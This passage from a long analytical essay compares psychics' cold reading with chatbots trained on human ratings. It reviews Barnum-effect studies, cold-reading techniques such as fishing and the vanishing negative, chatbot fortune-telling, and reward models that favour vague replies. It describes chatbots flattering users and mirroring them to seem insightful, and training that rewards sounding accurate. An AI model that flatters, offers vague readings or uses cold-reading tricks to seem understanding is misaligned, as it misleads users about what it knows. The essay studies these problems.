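Carlson asked the CPI's author, Harrison Gough, to search for earlier evidence that people can recognise accurate descriptions of themselves, and Gough found none. He seems to have missed a 1979 study in which Greene, Harris and Macon gave students their actual CPI profile and its inverse. According to Dickson and Kelly, seniors and graduate students reliably picked the real one. Second-year students did not, but there were only 17 of them, and in a second experiment second-year students were able to do it too.

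In that second experiment, the students also saw real and inverted results from an aptitude test covering skills such as verbal and numerical reasoning. They recognised their real aptitude results more reliably than their real personality profiles. One likely reason is that they had learned from years of marks how their abilities compared with those of other students, but had no similar feedback on traits such as dominance or sociability.

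Dickson and Kelly cite work by Dana and Fouke showing that people often have no trouble telling true feedback from false when it is specific. A description that mixes specific and general statements may be harder to judge, since Dickson and Kelly also raise the possibility that one or two strikingly accurate statements lead a reader to accept the rest.

Training seems to help people judge how informative a description is. In 1976 Schroeder and Lesyk asked people to judge a real sketch and a Barnum sketch. First-year psychology students saw no difference in how informative or useful they were, while clinical psychology students rated the real one higher on both.

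How well people recognize a description made for them also depends on what they compare it with. Wyman and Vyse's students chose between their own profile and another person's, and most chose correctly. Harris and Greene's students also saw a Barnum description, and rated it as more accurate than their own results. A user comparing two chatbot replies about themselves is often closer to the situation of Harris and Greene's students, because neither reply was written for somebody else. If one reply makes specific claims and gets a few details wrong while the other stays general, the user may well find the general one more accurate, perhaps correctly.

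## How does cold reading work, and do chatbots do the same?

Cold reading is a set of techniques for seeming to know a stranger by using general statements, guesses and the stranger's reactions. Forer's students could only accept or reject a finished sketch, whereas a psychic can change the description while talking with the client. In *Cold Reading*, the psychologist Ray Hyman (1977) published a recipe he had been giving his students since the 1950s so they could find out for themselves how easily it convinces people.

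### The techniques

The simplest cold reading is a memorised speech made of Barnum statements. In Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, Chris Roe mentions a performers' manual that recommends Forer's own statements. To find out what makes such a speech convincing, Hyman collected statements that at least 80% of Harvard students accepted as true of themselves, then asked other Harvard students how desirable each one was and whether it was true of many students or only a few. In the best sketches, about three-quarters of the statements were desirable and seemed true of few people, even though most students had accepted them as true of themselves. The rest were undesirable and seemed true of many.

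A paired opposite credits the client with both a trait and its opposite, like the double-headed statements in Dickson and Kelly's review. In *Cold Reading Techniques*, the magician Ian Rowland calls this the "rainbow ruse". One of his examples describes the client as punctual and reliable but occasionally in a last-minute rush, and most people can remember being both.

Cold readers also make guesses that sound more like facts but are likely to be true. The Skeptics Society's *10 Easy Psychic Lessons* suggests guessing a scar on the knee, a box of old photographs or a watch that no longer works. Roe describes a 1997 newspaper survey by Susan Blackmore in which almost a third of respondents accepted each of several such statements, for example that they had a scar on their left knee or had been to France in the past year. Respondents thought the statements were more likely to be true of other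 people than of themselves, so underestimating how many others have the same scar can't fully explain why these guesses impress people.

A reader can also make many guesses in quick succession. If each of six independent guesses is true of a third of people, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (2/3)^6, or about 91%, and on average two will be right. Roe cites a report that the medium Rebecca Rosen gave 72 first names in a single show. Roe found little evidence that clients remember the accurate parts of a reading better than the inaccurate ones, although forgetting is the usual explanation for why wrong guesses do so little harm. A more important reason may be that the reader drops a wrong guess at once and spends the next few minutes on a right one.

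A cold reader can phrase some questions so that either answer seems to confirm a correct guess. Suppose the reader asks, "You don't have a sister, do you?" A client who says no will hear "No, I didn't think so", and a client who says yes will hear "Yes, I felt there was a sister". Magicians call this the vanishing negative. It works because, as Rowland points out, clients never learn what the reader would have said to the other answer.

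The most skilled part of cold reading is using the client's reactions. Hyman advises cold readers to start with broad topics, watch the client's eyes and posture, and follow whichever topic gets a response. A reader can also phrase statements as questions to get the client to supply details, then repeat those details later, which Hyman calls "fishing". He once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did 75% of the talking. Afterwards she insisted that she had not said a word, and she praised the reader for telling her things she had said herself.

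Fishing works even when the reader cannot see the client. Denis Dutton (1988), in *The cold reading technique*, analysed recordings of a medium he calls "Betty", who took calls on a national radio programme. With one caller, Maureen, Betty had only an elderly, Irish-sounding voice and a few sentences to go on. Maureen readily remembered a donkey cart but could not place a row of red-brick houses. Betty firmly told her that she hadn't lived there, then said that a dear friend had. When Maureen asked about her "prickly" mother-in-law, Betty said the dead woman had been rather discontented, and Maureen was amazed.

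Hot reading uses facts the reader gathered beforehand. Hyman describes an assistant who searches the coat a client left outside the consulting room, and Roe notes that social media have made such research much easier. Hot readers mix what they have found with general statements, so that the client cannot easily separate the two.

### A short reading, step by step

Suppose that Anna, who is about 50, visits a tarot reader for the first time. The reader turns over a card and begins with a paired opposite: "You're patient with people, but you can be sharp when someone takes advantage of you." Anna smiles, and the reader goes on, "I'm seeing a letter, or a hospital, and some worry about money." All three are likely to fit a woman of Anna's age. She looks up at the word "hospital", so the reader drops the letter and the money.

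A cold reader asks Anna, "You don't work in a hospital, do you?" She says no, but her mother has just come out of one. "No, I felt it was family," the reader replies. "An older woman." Because the question was phrased in the negative, the reader can treat Anna's "no" as confirmation even though the guess was wrong, and "an older woman" adds nothing to what she has just said. If Anna had said she was a nurse, the reader would have claimed to have seen her caring for people.

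The reader now says that Anna's mother is afraid of being a burden, which is true of many elderly patients. Anna answers that her mother said exactly that last week. They talk about Anna's job for ten minutes before the reader returns to the cards and says, "Your mother won't ask for help after the hospital, so you will have to offer it." That evening, Anna tells her husband that the reader knew about her mother's stay in hospital, although Anna had mentioned it herself.

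### Readers who learn from their clients

Some cold readers believe in their own powers. Hyman began reading palms in his teens to add to his income from magic shows. He did not believe in palmistry, but he acted as if he did, and his clients were so satisfied that after a few years he became a firm believer. Then Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist he respected, suggested telling clients the opposite of what he read in their palms. To Hyman's "surprise and horror", the reversed readings were just as successful.

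Hyman (2012) recalls in *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop* that some of what he told these clients was quite definite. According to the palmistry books, for example, a break a third of the way along the head line meant a serious condition of the head or brain at around the age of 30. Clients confirmed such claims surprisingly often, and Hyman switched from journalism to psychology at university in the hope of finding out why.

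Dutton tells a similar story about a scientist in New Zealand who practised astrology as a postgraduate. He had doubts, but his clients kept telling him that his readings were "amazingly accurate". He began to understand what he was doing only after a client praised a horoscope that he later realised he had cast completely wrongly. In *Artifacts in reasoning*, Dean and Kelly argue that astrologers can hardly avoid believing in astrology if their clients will be satisfied anyway.

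These readers are the closest precedent for training a chatbot on approval. A reader who keeps the phrases that please clients and drops the rest can become a good cold reader without intending to. Developers do something similar when they make a language model's higher-rated replies more likely. Hyman's reversed readings show how such feedback can fail. If clients approve of a reading and its opposite equally often, their approval does not indicate which is true. A reward model fitted to that approval would give both readings the same score, so training on those scores would not favour the true one.

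The evidence for this precedent is thin. Hyman tried his reversed readings on only a few clients, and both stories are about how readers came to believe in their methods. Neither man recorded how his wording changed as clients praised or rejected it, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that they learned their technique from clients' approval.

Clients may also approve of a reading for reasons other than its accuracy. One of Freud's patients never had children but still spoke warmly of a fortune-teller who had promised her twins. Freud concluded that the fortune-teller had sensed what the patient wanted to hear. Readings may also have some real benefit. Roe cites a study in which paying clients rated readings from anonymous psychics as more valuable counselling than orthodox psychological techniques. A high rating alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a reading was accurate, comforting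 or merely welcome.

### The argument that chatbots are accidental psychics

In February 2023 Eden wrote that using ChatGPT sometimes felt like having a cold reading from a psychic. His example was Bing's description of Martin Bryant, which gave a reasonably good summary of Bryant's public work, mentioning a tweet about aliens invading Earth, and then made generic criticisms. The post gave Baldur Bjarnason the idea for a much longer argument, which he published that July.

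Bjarnason compared using a chatbot to a psychic's con, stage by stage. Sceptics rarely visit psychics, and people who doubt chatbots are less likely to use them, so both audiences select themselves. Publicity then shapes what users expect. Warnings about "hallucinations" provide an excuse for mistakes, much as psychics warn that the spirits may be hard to hear. Most users take an answer and leave, but some start a conversation and treat each reply as a thoughtful response to them in particular. In Bjarnason's view, each reply is only a statistically likely continuation of what they typed, and they supply the meaning themselves, becoming more convinced the longer they talk.

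Bjarnason thought that training on human ratings made this worse. Raters rank whole replies and do not correct individual errors. He argued that most raters are low-paid workers who have neither the expertise nor the time to check facts, so they judge replies by tone and sentence structure. He concluded that ratings reward replies that sound accurate, and that training therefore selects for Barnum statements, likely guesses, guesses in quick succession and vanishing negatives. He thought developers had done this by accident and fooled themselves, as many psychics do.

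In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "a fantastic analysis". But a blogger complained in *A psychic's con* (2025) that Bjarnason's title and some of his early statements seemed designed to rule out other explanations.

### What survives of the argument

Bjarnason's claim about incentives is plausible, and researchers can test it on preference data. He had no such data and quoted no chatbot replies containing the techniques he listed. Eden's example contains Barnum statements but no vanishing negatives.

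Bjarnason's argument also combines subjective validation in users with a different error in annotators. If annotators have no time to check facts and judge by tone, they could rate a confident but wrong answer about tax law as highly as a horoscope. Judging by tone would favour vague replies only if they tended to sound better than specific ones, which may be true, but he assumed it.

His essay made the wider claim that the apparent intelligence of language models exists only in the user's mind. Part of his case is that their replies are "statistically generic", which confuses a likely reply with a generic one. A Barnum statement is generic because it would suit almost anyone, however the writer arrived at it. A chatbot's reply can be likely given a particular question and useless as an answer to most others. If someone asks a chatbot to multiply 17 by 24, the likely continuation is "408",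 which would be wrong for nearly every other multiplication.

This wider claim fails because systems built on language models have solved problems whose answers a machine checks. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search for proofs, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a user who reads meaning into a bad proof cannot make it pass. Bjarnason was writing about the much weaker models of 2023, but his explanation did not allow for a model succeeding without a willing audience.

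He was right that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an answer is accurate, especially when the answer can't be checked automatically. A model that can prove theorems can still write vague statements that seem personal, like those in a horoscope.

### How a few true details make praise convincing

Willison got his flattering description by asking ChatGPT for one thing that he "may not know" about himself. This wording makes the answer hard to reject, because people usually check a remark about themselves against their memories, and they would not expect to remember a talent they had never noticed. ChatGPT's reply used similar wording, describing his balance of functionality and creativity as something he might not "fully recognize". Willison could therefore take the reply as correct if he recognised this balance and as a discovery if he did not. This was in effect a vanishing negative,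 although Willison's question invited it.

The stored notes served the same purpose as hot reading. They let ChatGPT mention two real projects, which it followed with general praise. Hyman tells cold readers that a client who believes the reader knows one thing they could not have learned by normal means will assume the reader knows everything. Eden's example also began with a true detail, giving Bryant's real tweet in the first paragraph and the Barnum statements in the second. In both cases, the true details were evidence that the system had some information about the man, but not that its judgements of his character were right.

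People may be impressed by a reading even if it makes no use of the information they gave. Dutton describes an experiment in which Snyder and Shenkel had bogus astrologers give everyone the same horoscope. On a five-point scale, its average rating was 3.24 from people who had given no birth information, 3.76 from those who had given their month of birth, and 4.38 from those who had given the full date. (Hyman's article has 4.98 for the last group, which is probably a misprint.) Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months has told it far more than a date of birth, and might expect deeper insight as a result.

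Willison guarded against the effect by reading the stored notes before asking the question. He wrote that "the illusion instantly fell apart", because he could see that the praise was based only on his having mentioned some projects. Many people who had enjoyed their own results did not like hearing this. He acknowledged that someone with fuller and more personal notes might get a better-grounded answer, and that even a horoscope can prompt useful reflection.

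His defence has since become harder to use. In 2024 ChatGPT could consult only the current conversation, its short notes and any custom instructions from the user. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that from April 2025 ChatGPT's memory could draw on all of a user's past chats. With more material, ChatGPT is more likely to say something true of this user and few others. But the user can compare a paragraph of praise with a handful of notes much more easily than with a year of conversations.

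### Where the comparison breaks down

Many psychics set out to deceive their clients, while nobody seems to have designed chatbots to give cold readings. But cold reading can work without intent to deceive, as it did for the New Zealand astrologer, whose clients were just as impressed.

A more important difference is that chatbots often have real context. In 1977, Hyman called Doctor, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, "a primitive cold reader". Doctor imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what people typed, turning their statements into questions and falling back on stock phrases such as "Please go on" when it found nothing to use. It could tell users only what they had already told it. If someone pastes a tenancy agreement into a modern chatbot and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, the reply can point to the relevant clause and explain a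 law the user had never heard of.

People can't tell these cases apart by whether they feel understood. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people describe a personal problem and then ask an unseen counsellor yes-or-no questions. The answers came from a table of random numbers. Hyman reports that the typical participant was still sure the counsellor had fully understood the problem and was giving sound advice. A user's impression that a chatbot understands them is therefore weak evidence that it does, even when the chatbot has read everything they wrote.

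Chatbots can also give specific answers on request. A cold reader who claims to sense the letter M would rather not be asked for the full name, but a user can ask a chatbot for a date, a working program or the source of a claim. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to put her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, it answered that he had mentioned being there before.

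A hot reader would have kept that source secret. A chatbot's explanation of its answer may be wrong or incomplete, but users can at least look for the message it refers to. If Willison had asked ChatGPT in 2024 for evidence of his "natural ability", it could have cited only the few notes about his projects.

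## Do people overrate what an AI system says about them?

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition*, ran an experiment much like Forer's, with an AI system as one of the supposed sources of the predictions. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the 238 who completed the study and passed the attention checks. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game. Over ten rounds, they divided $10,000 of virtual money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments. The researchers promised to use all this information to predict how each person would invest in future, but they had written the predictions in advance, using ChatGPT-4 to vary the wording.

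Each participant read three predictions in random order. One supposedly came from an AI model, one from astrology and one from personality psychology. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, all three described them as rational investors who would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness.

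### Flattering predictions seem more personal

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiment, compared the two halves. The figures below, for the prediction attributed to AI, come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants.

| Quality | Positive prediction | Negative prediction | Positive higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
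| Personalisation | 5.50 | 3.88 | 42% |
| Validity | 5.20 | 3.83 | 36% |
| Reliability | 4.30 | 3.39 | 27% |
| Usefulness | 4.53 | 3.72 | 22% |

The percentages depend on how the scale is numbered. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the increase in validity would be 48%. It is safer to say that positive predictions raised perceived validity by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also had doubts about what they read. They rated the negative predictions below the scale's midpoint of 4 on all four qualities, and rated even the positive ones only slightly above it for reliability.

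The result for personalisation matters most for training. Participants found the positive version much more personal, even though neither version used anything they had revealed about themselves. If annotators do the same, telling them to reward replies that feel tailored to the user would partly reward flattery.

This experiment cannot show whether people overrate general statements, because it varied only how favourable the predictions were. Neither version was a Barnum statement, since about half of all investors might be called rational and the rest impulsive. The predictions were also fixed text labelled "AI", and no language model wrote anything about an individual participant.

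It is also unclear how many participants were wrong. The thesis calls the predictions "demonstrably false", but nobody compared them with how participants had played the game or could yet know how their future investments would perform. Someone who had just spent ten rounds investing cautiously had some reason to accept "rational" and reject "impulsive". Snyder and Shenkel's 1976 objection applies here too, because making a statement more favourable can also make it true of more people.

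### Does it matter that an AI is the supposed author?

Participants rated the AI prediction 0.66 points more valid than the astrological one, but no more valid than the one from personality psychology. Bad news lowered the ratings by about the same amount for all three sources. People in this experiment treated AI much as they treated a personality test. But they saw all three labels, which may have encouraged them to rate astrology lower by comparison.

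Lee and colleagues were more interested in who believed the AI prediction. In their regression, people who rated the astrological prediction one point higher rated the AI prediction 0.31 points higher on average, with their rating of the personality prediction and their other measured traits held constant. The equivalent figure for the personality prediction was 0.46. The researchers call this pattern "rational superstition", meaning that people trust AI more through intuition and mental shortcuts than through critical evaluation.

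Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. In Lee's examples, the three predictions open differently but make the same claims in almost the same words. Someone who thinks of themselves as a rational investor would naturally agree with all three, whatever they think of astrology. Some people also tend to rate everything highly. A better test would have put a different claim under each label.

Participants' answers to a separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs are better evidence. Scores ranged from 15 to 95, and people who scored 20 points higher rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. But this was also true of the personality prediction, so these people may be more willing to believe predictions of any kind. More analytical thinkers were not significantly more sceptical, which is a reason to doubt that careful raters would avoid the bias.

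### Fortune-telling with chatbots

Many young people in China now consult chatbots for fortune-telling. *Divination by Prompt* collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and used a language model to classify the attitudes in them. About 43% expressed belief in the readings and 18% disbelief, while most of the rest were neutral or unclear. The study also included interviews with 26 users and six professional diviners.

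Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, classified 1,045 posts from Xiaohongshu and Weibo by hand. The posts show that people can enjoy a reading without believing it. While 61% were positive about fortune-telling with chatbots, only 28% expressed trust in the results. Another 36% were sceptical, and their writers often asked whether the chatbot was flattering them on purpose.

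Neither set of percentages describes users in general. *Divination by Prompt* searched for posts that combined DeepSeek's name with a popular term for mystical practices, and people with no interest in these practices rarely write or comment on such posts. The platform also promotes posts that provoke a strong reaction. Lin and colleagues note that their data leave out people who consult a chatbot but never post about it.

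Lin and colleagues also interviewed 20 people who had already used chatbots for fortune-telling, and had them try it again during the interview. Seventeen asked about their future, such as whether a paper would be accepted, and rated their confidence in the outcome from 0 to 100% before and after the reading. Eleven became more confident, one became less confident, and five did not change. Across all 17, confidence rose by about 7 points on average. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, was 9.53 points.

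The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of this rise the readings caused. Talking for several minutes about one's hopes with an interested researcher might also raise confidence. In addition, the ratings measured belief in a future event, not in the accuracy of a description.

Seven interviewees found the results vague and general, and 17 noticed that the chatbot catered to their tone and expectations. Yet five of the seven who complained of vagueness gave a rating 5 or 10 points higher after the reading than before it. A reading may still influence people who notice that it is vague.

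Some users made vague readings useful by supplying the missing detail. One interviewee took the warning "pay attention to your kidneys" to mean that she should go to bed earlier. This is subjective validation, though her conclusion was sensible. *Divination by Prompt* cites research by Ling on users who "retell" their fortunes, adding context and changing the prompt until the chatbot gives an answer they like. They accept the final reading partly because it is agreeable.

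Chatbot users can also test a reading by submitting the same birth details twice, which most clients of a human fortune-teller would find awkward or expensive. Some users did this, received contradictory readings and concluded that the chatbot was inaccurate. They could compare the two versions side by side, whereas Hyman had to reverse his palm readings deliberately to learn that clients would accept either version.

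### Life stories from fifty thoughts

In the studies above, the chatbots had little real information about the people they described. In a 2023 experiment, researchers gave ChatGPT-4 much more. Each of the 26 participants wrote down 50 passing thoughts over 48 hours. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 these thoughts, along with details such as age, marital status, job and religious beliefs, and had it write a "personal narrative", an account of the story the person tells about their own life. Twenty-five of the 26 participants called their narrative mostly or completely accurate. Nineteen found it surprising, and 19 said it had taught them or made them aware of something about themselves.

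The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had written accurate narratives, but they used no decoys or generic narrative for comparison. Forer gave his 39 students the same sketch, and 34 of them (87%) gave it one of the top two ratings. The scales were worded differently, but a rating of 96% is not far above what a description can get with no information about the person.

The participants may also have been unusually receptive. The researchers recruited them from a university and a website about happiness, and only 26 of the 95 people who filled in the first questionnaire finished the study. People who had spent two days recording their thoughts were probably keen to learn something from them.

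In a second part of the experiment, which called for more specific claims, the researchers gave each finished narrative to ChatGPT in a new session and asked for 25 thoughts that such a person might have. Of the 26 participants, 14 (54%) called these thoughts mostly or completely accurate, compared with 96% for the narratives. A particular thought is easier to reject than an account of one's life, so the drop is consistent with the narratives having appealed to participants partly because they were general. But ChatGPT may also have done worse because it had less information in the new session, where it saw only the narrative.

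Decoy narratives about other people would help to settle the matter if those people were similar to the participant in age and circumstances, or if the narratives left such details out. Otherwise, a 70-year-old widow could easily reject a narrative about a student, which would not show that her own was perceptive. Participants might still recognise their own recorded thoughts in the text, an objection Currey raised about questionnaires, so the fairest comparison would cover only what ChatGPT had inferred from those thoughts.

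Some experiments on personalised AI include similar comparisons. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) had 20 people rank three model-written replies to each of several scenarios: one based on a profile the model had inferred from the person's own messages, one based on their answers to a questionnaire, and one generic. In one condition of *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), the AI adapted to a randomly assigned profile, which works much like a decoy. These experiments concern suitable replies and creative work, but the same designs could test descriptions of character.

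### When a high rating is deserved

ChatGPT's narratives may have been as good as the participants thought. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models score people on the Big Five traits from their spontaneous thoughts or daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's own questionnaire answers at least as closely as ratings by people who know them typically do. Averaging the scores of several models gave the best agreement. The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health, so they reflected more than how people answer questionnaires.

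The University of Michigan announcement *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* states that AI can judge personality as accurately as "those closest to you", or more so. It also states that the study of more than 160 people did not directly compare the models with friends or relatives. The comparison relies on levels of agreement found in other research.

Even so, this is strong evidence that a model's description of a person can be accurate and specific to them. A Barnum sketch gives everyone the same description, so it cannot distinguish a sociable person from a shy one. A model's scores can agree with people's own ratings across a group only if they differ from person to person and rank people in mostly the same order as those ratings.

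A model's ratings of people can correlate with their self-ratings and still flatter them. Suppose three people rate their own emotional stability at 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and a model rates them at 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but the model rates everyone a point higher than they rate themselves. Something like this seems to happen in practice. When ChatGPT estimated the personalities of 155 Czech people from short texts, it did about as well as human raters, but its estimates were positively biased on every trait.

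Scoring a trait is also a different task from describing it, so a model whose scores are accurate could write a specific description but may not. It may correctly infer that someone is disorganised, yet tell them that they have "a flexible and creative approach to structure", which many organised people would also accept as a description of themselves.

### Can people feel the difference?

People do notice real personalisation to some extent. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants repeatedly discussed relationship advice with a language model. Compared with a control group, participants rated the model as more personalised by 0.67 standard deviations when it was personalised through its memory, and by 0.79 when it was personalised through a survey. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen user of a personalised model would rate it higher than a randomly chosen control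 participant rated theirs about 70% of the time.

The positive predictions in Lee's experiment had a similar effect without any personalisation. Based on the averages and spreads in the thesis, they raised perceived personalisation by about 0.9 standard deviations. The two experiments used different questions and different participants, so comparing them can't establish whether flattery works better than knowledge of the person. But both affect ratings of how personal a reply feels, and it is impossible to tell from the rating alone which one caused it.

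According to *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions* (2026), users of mental health chatbots name generic replies as one of the chatbots' main shortcomings, and some people put considerable effort into writing prompts that make ChatGPT respond to their own needs. These findings count against the idea that people will accept any vague reply. They are weaker evidence about vague replies that users mistake for personal ones, because those users would not complain that the reply was generic.

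Personalisation does not always produce a better response. Lee cites an experiment in which personalised film recommendations scored slightly lower for quality than non-personalised ones, although the difference was not significant. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored political messages using up to nine facts about the reader. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than a well-written generic one. Other studies found small advantages for tailored messages. These studies measured persuasiveness rather than accuracy, but if a good generic message often works nearly as well, training on ratings may do little to teach a model the harder skill of tailoring.

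### Warmth and the feeling of being understood

A reply can also make users feel understood through its tone. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who sought emotional support from AI, found that chatbots often adopted styles, words and names that participants liked, such as "mate" or "brother". One participant, Syrl, mentioned an earlier conversation about self-fulfilling prophecies and asked how to stop attracting the same kind of people. The chatbot copied Syrl's "lol" and said that of course it remembered. It added that such prophecies "keep us stuck in loops until we consciously break them", a remark that would suit almost anyone who raised the subject.

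People's beliefs about a chatbot also affect how empathetic it seems. Lee describes an experiment in which people led to believe that an AI had caring motives found it more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed better. Users who expect warmth may therefore find it in replies that others would consider ordinary.

Researchers can separate the effect of a text from the effect of its label by telling only some readers who wrote it. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* used this approach in four studies with 985 participants. Participants wrote stories from their own lives, then rated their empathy toward the narrators of other stories, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. In two of the studies, participants learned before rating each story whether a person or an AI had written it. For some comparisons, ChatGPT received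 the participant's story and wrote a fictional one about a similar experience. These ratings measure how much readers feel for a narrator, whereas a user who rates a chatbot's reply may be judging how much the chatbot seems to feel for them. The same method would work for descriptions of character if researchers gave all readers identical descriptions and told only half the readers that an AI was the author.

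## Does preference data reward vague and generic replies?

Suppose a runner tells a chatbot that her left knee has hurt since she switched to hilly routes. The chatbot could reply that knee pain has many causes, that recovery takes time and that she should listen to her body. This reply is vague because it makes only broad claims. Advice to put ice on the knee for 20 minutes would be precise but generic, since it would suit almost anyone with a sore knee. An explanation that running downhill puts extra strain on the joint behind the kneecap would be specific to her question. Any of these replies could also be familiar, meaning its wording is easy to predict.

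A reply can be vague, generic or familiar, and raters might favour one of these qualities without favouring the others. Researchers have measured how people and models respond to vague and familiar replies, but have studied generic replies much less.

### Vague answers to research questions

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether people and reward models prefer vague replies. They used 100 questions about research on language processing, such as how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. People had written 78 for an earlier dataset, and the team generated 22 more on similar topics. They chose this subject because scientific questions call for precise answers, so a preference for vague answers would clearly be a fault.

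OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to sound comprehensive by mentioning many aspects of the topic without explaining any in detail. It then rewrote this vague version to be more precise, going deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer. Because both replies had been rewritten, a side effect of rewriting is less likely to have decided the comparison.

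Three people judged each pair, and the majority's pick counted as the human choice. The researchers then calculated each reward model's skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the vague reply higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the reply it scores higher differs from the human choice. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. For example, if people preferred the vague reply in 15 of 100 pairs, and the model scored it higher in 15 different pairs, miscalibration would be 30%.

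The four reward models picked the vague reply in about 61% of pairs on average, while people probably picked it in only 10% to 20%. The human figure is a rough estimate, because Bharadwaj and colleagues show that rate only as a bar in a chart. Across the five features they studied (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), people and reward models differed by 20.5 percentage points on average. Subtracting the gaps for length, structure and jargon from the sum of all five leaves about 50 points for sycophancy and vagueness together. Most of those points must come from vagueness, because they describe the human and model rates for sycophancy as similar.

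Miscalibration for vagueness was above 50%, meaning the reward models disagreed with people slightly more than half the time. Three general-purpose models used as LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also differed most from human choices on length and vagueness.

These results are better evidence that reward models don't penalize vagueness as people do than that they strongly favor it. If a single model picked the vague reply 61 times in 100, its choices would be barely distinguishable from random ones. The often-quoted correlations don't settle the question because they are averages over all five features. The presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, but for length alone the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67.

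For vague replies, the comparison also relies on a narrow group of human judges. The researchers hired crowd workers for the other four features, but judging the vague replies required knowledge of the field, so three of the paper's own authors did it. They knew the experiment's purpose and may have spotted the vague rewrites easily. Even so, according to the agreement figure they report, all three chose the same reply in only about 57% of the pairs. Crowd workers with no background in the subject might have been more impressed by a broad overview, since Schroeder and Lesyk's first-year students found a Barnum sketch as informative as a real one.

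The vague and specific replies may also have differed in format. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague reply is a bulleted list of eight headings, while the specific one is in paragraphs. Their reward models scored structured replies higher than unstructured ones 89.5% of the time. If many vague rewrites turned into lists, some of the models' apparent preference for vagueness was a preference for lists. People liked structure about as much as the models did, so the lists would also have made the vague replies more appealing to them, yet they still preferred the specific ones.

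### Did the training data favour vagueness?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove wrong. Meehl had a similar worry about trivial personality reports. But Bharadwaj and colleagues' own count of the training data suggests the opposite.

All four reward models had learned from the Skywork collection, about 80,000 pairs of replies with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. The researchers had GPT-4o label a sample of 2,500 pairs for vagueness:

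| | Rejected reply vague | Rejected reply not vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferred reply vague** | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| **Preferred reply not vague** | 45.8% | 50.3% |

When only one reply in a pair was vague, it was preferred about 4% of the time. By this measure, the data strongly favored replies that weren't vague, but the reward models did not learn this pattern.

The count is probably exaggerated. The labelling instructions identified the "chosen" and "rejected" replies, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to find fault with the rejected one. Hiding that information and showing the replies in random order would give a fairer count. Still, this flaw is unlikely to have reversed the direction of a difference as large as 45.8% to 2.1%.

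Calling these preferences human, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do, is also misleading. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists the source of Skywork's labels as "hybrid", meaning a mixture of people and machines. About a tenth of the collection, 8,504 pairs, comes from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), in which no rater chose between the replies. Park and colleagues had language models write attractive but wrong replies, then marked those as rejected. The sources here do not give the exact share of the remaining labels that came from people.

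 "Hybrid" therefore leaves open how many of the labels came from people, who can have supplied nine-tenths of them at most.

The *OffsetBias* pairs might have trained reward models to penalize detail. In 3,062 of them, the rejected reply was GPT-4's answer to a similar but different question, and it tended to be more concrete than the correct answer it was paired with. Park and colleagues warn that a collection of such counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. It is a guess that this explains the reward models' tolerance of vague replies, but researchers could test it by training the same models without these pairs.

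### Teaching a reward model to reject vague replies

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on 1,000 new pairs of replies to make them favor vague replies less. To create each pair, they took one in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to make it vague, and kept the preferred reply as the winner. After this training, the models picked the vague reply about 30 percentage points less often. Miscalibration for vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but the test had only 100 questions, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about 9 to 36 points.

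They also tried correcting the biases toward length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 new pairs for each. The table shows how often people and reward models preferred the longer, more technical or vaguer reply.

| Feature | People | Reward models before | Reward models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 45.2% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | about 23% |
| Vagueness | 10–20% (estimated above) | about 61% | 38.5% |

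The repair lowered scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by only about 0.9% on average, and it needs no new human ratings.

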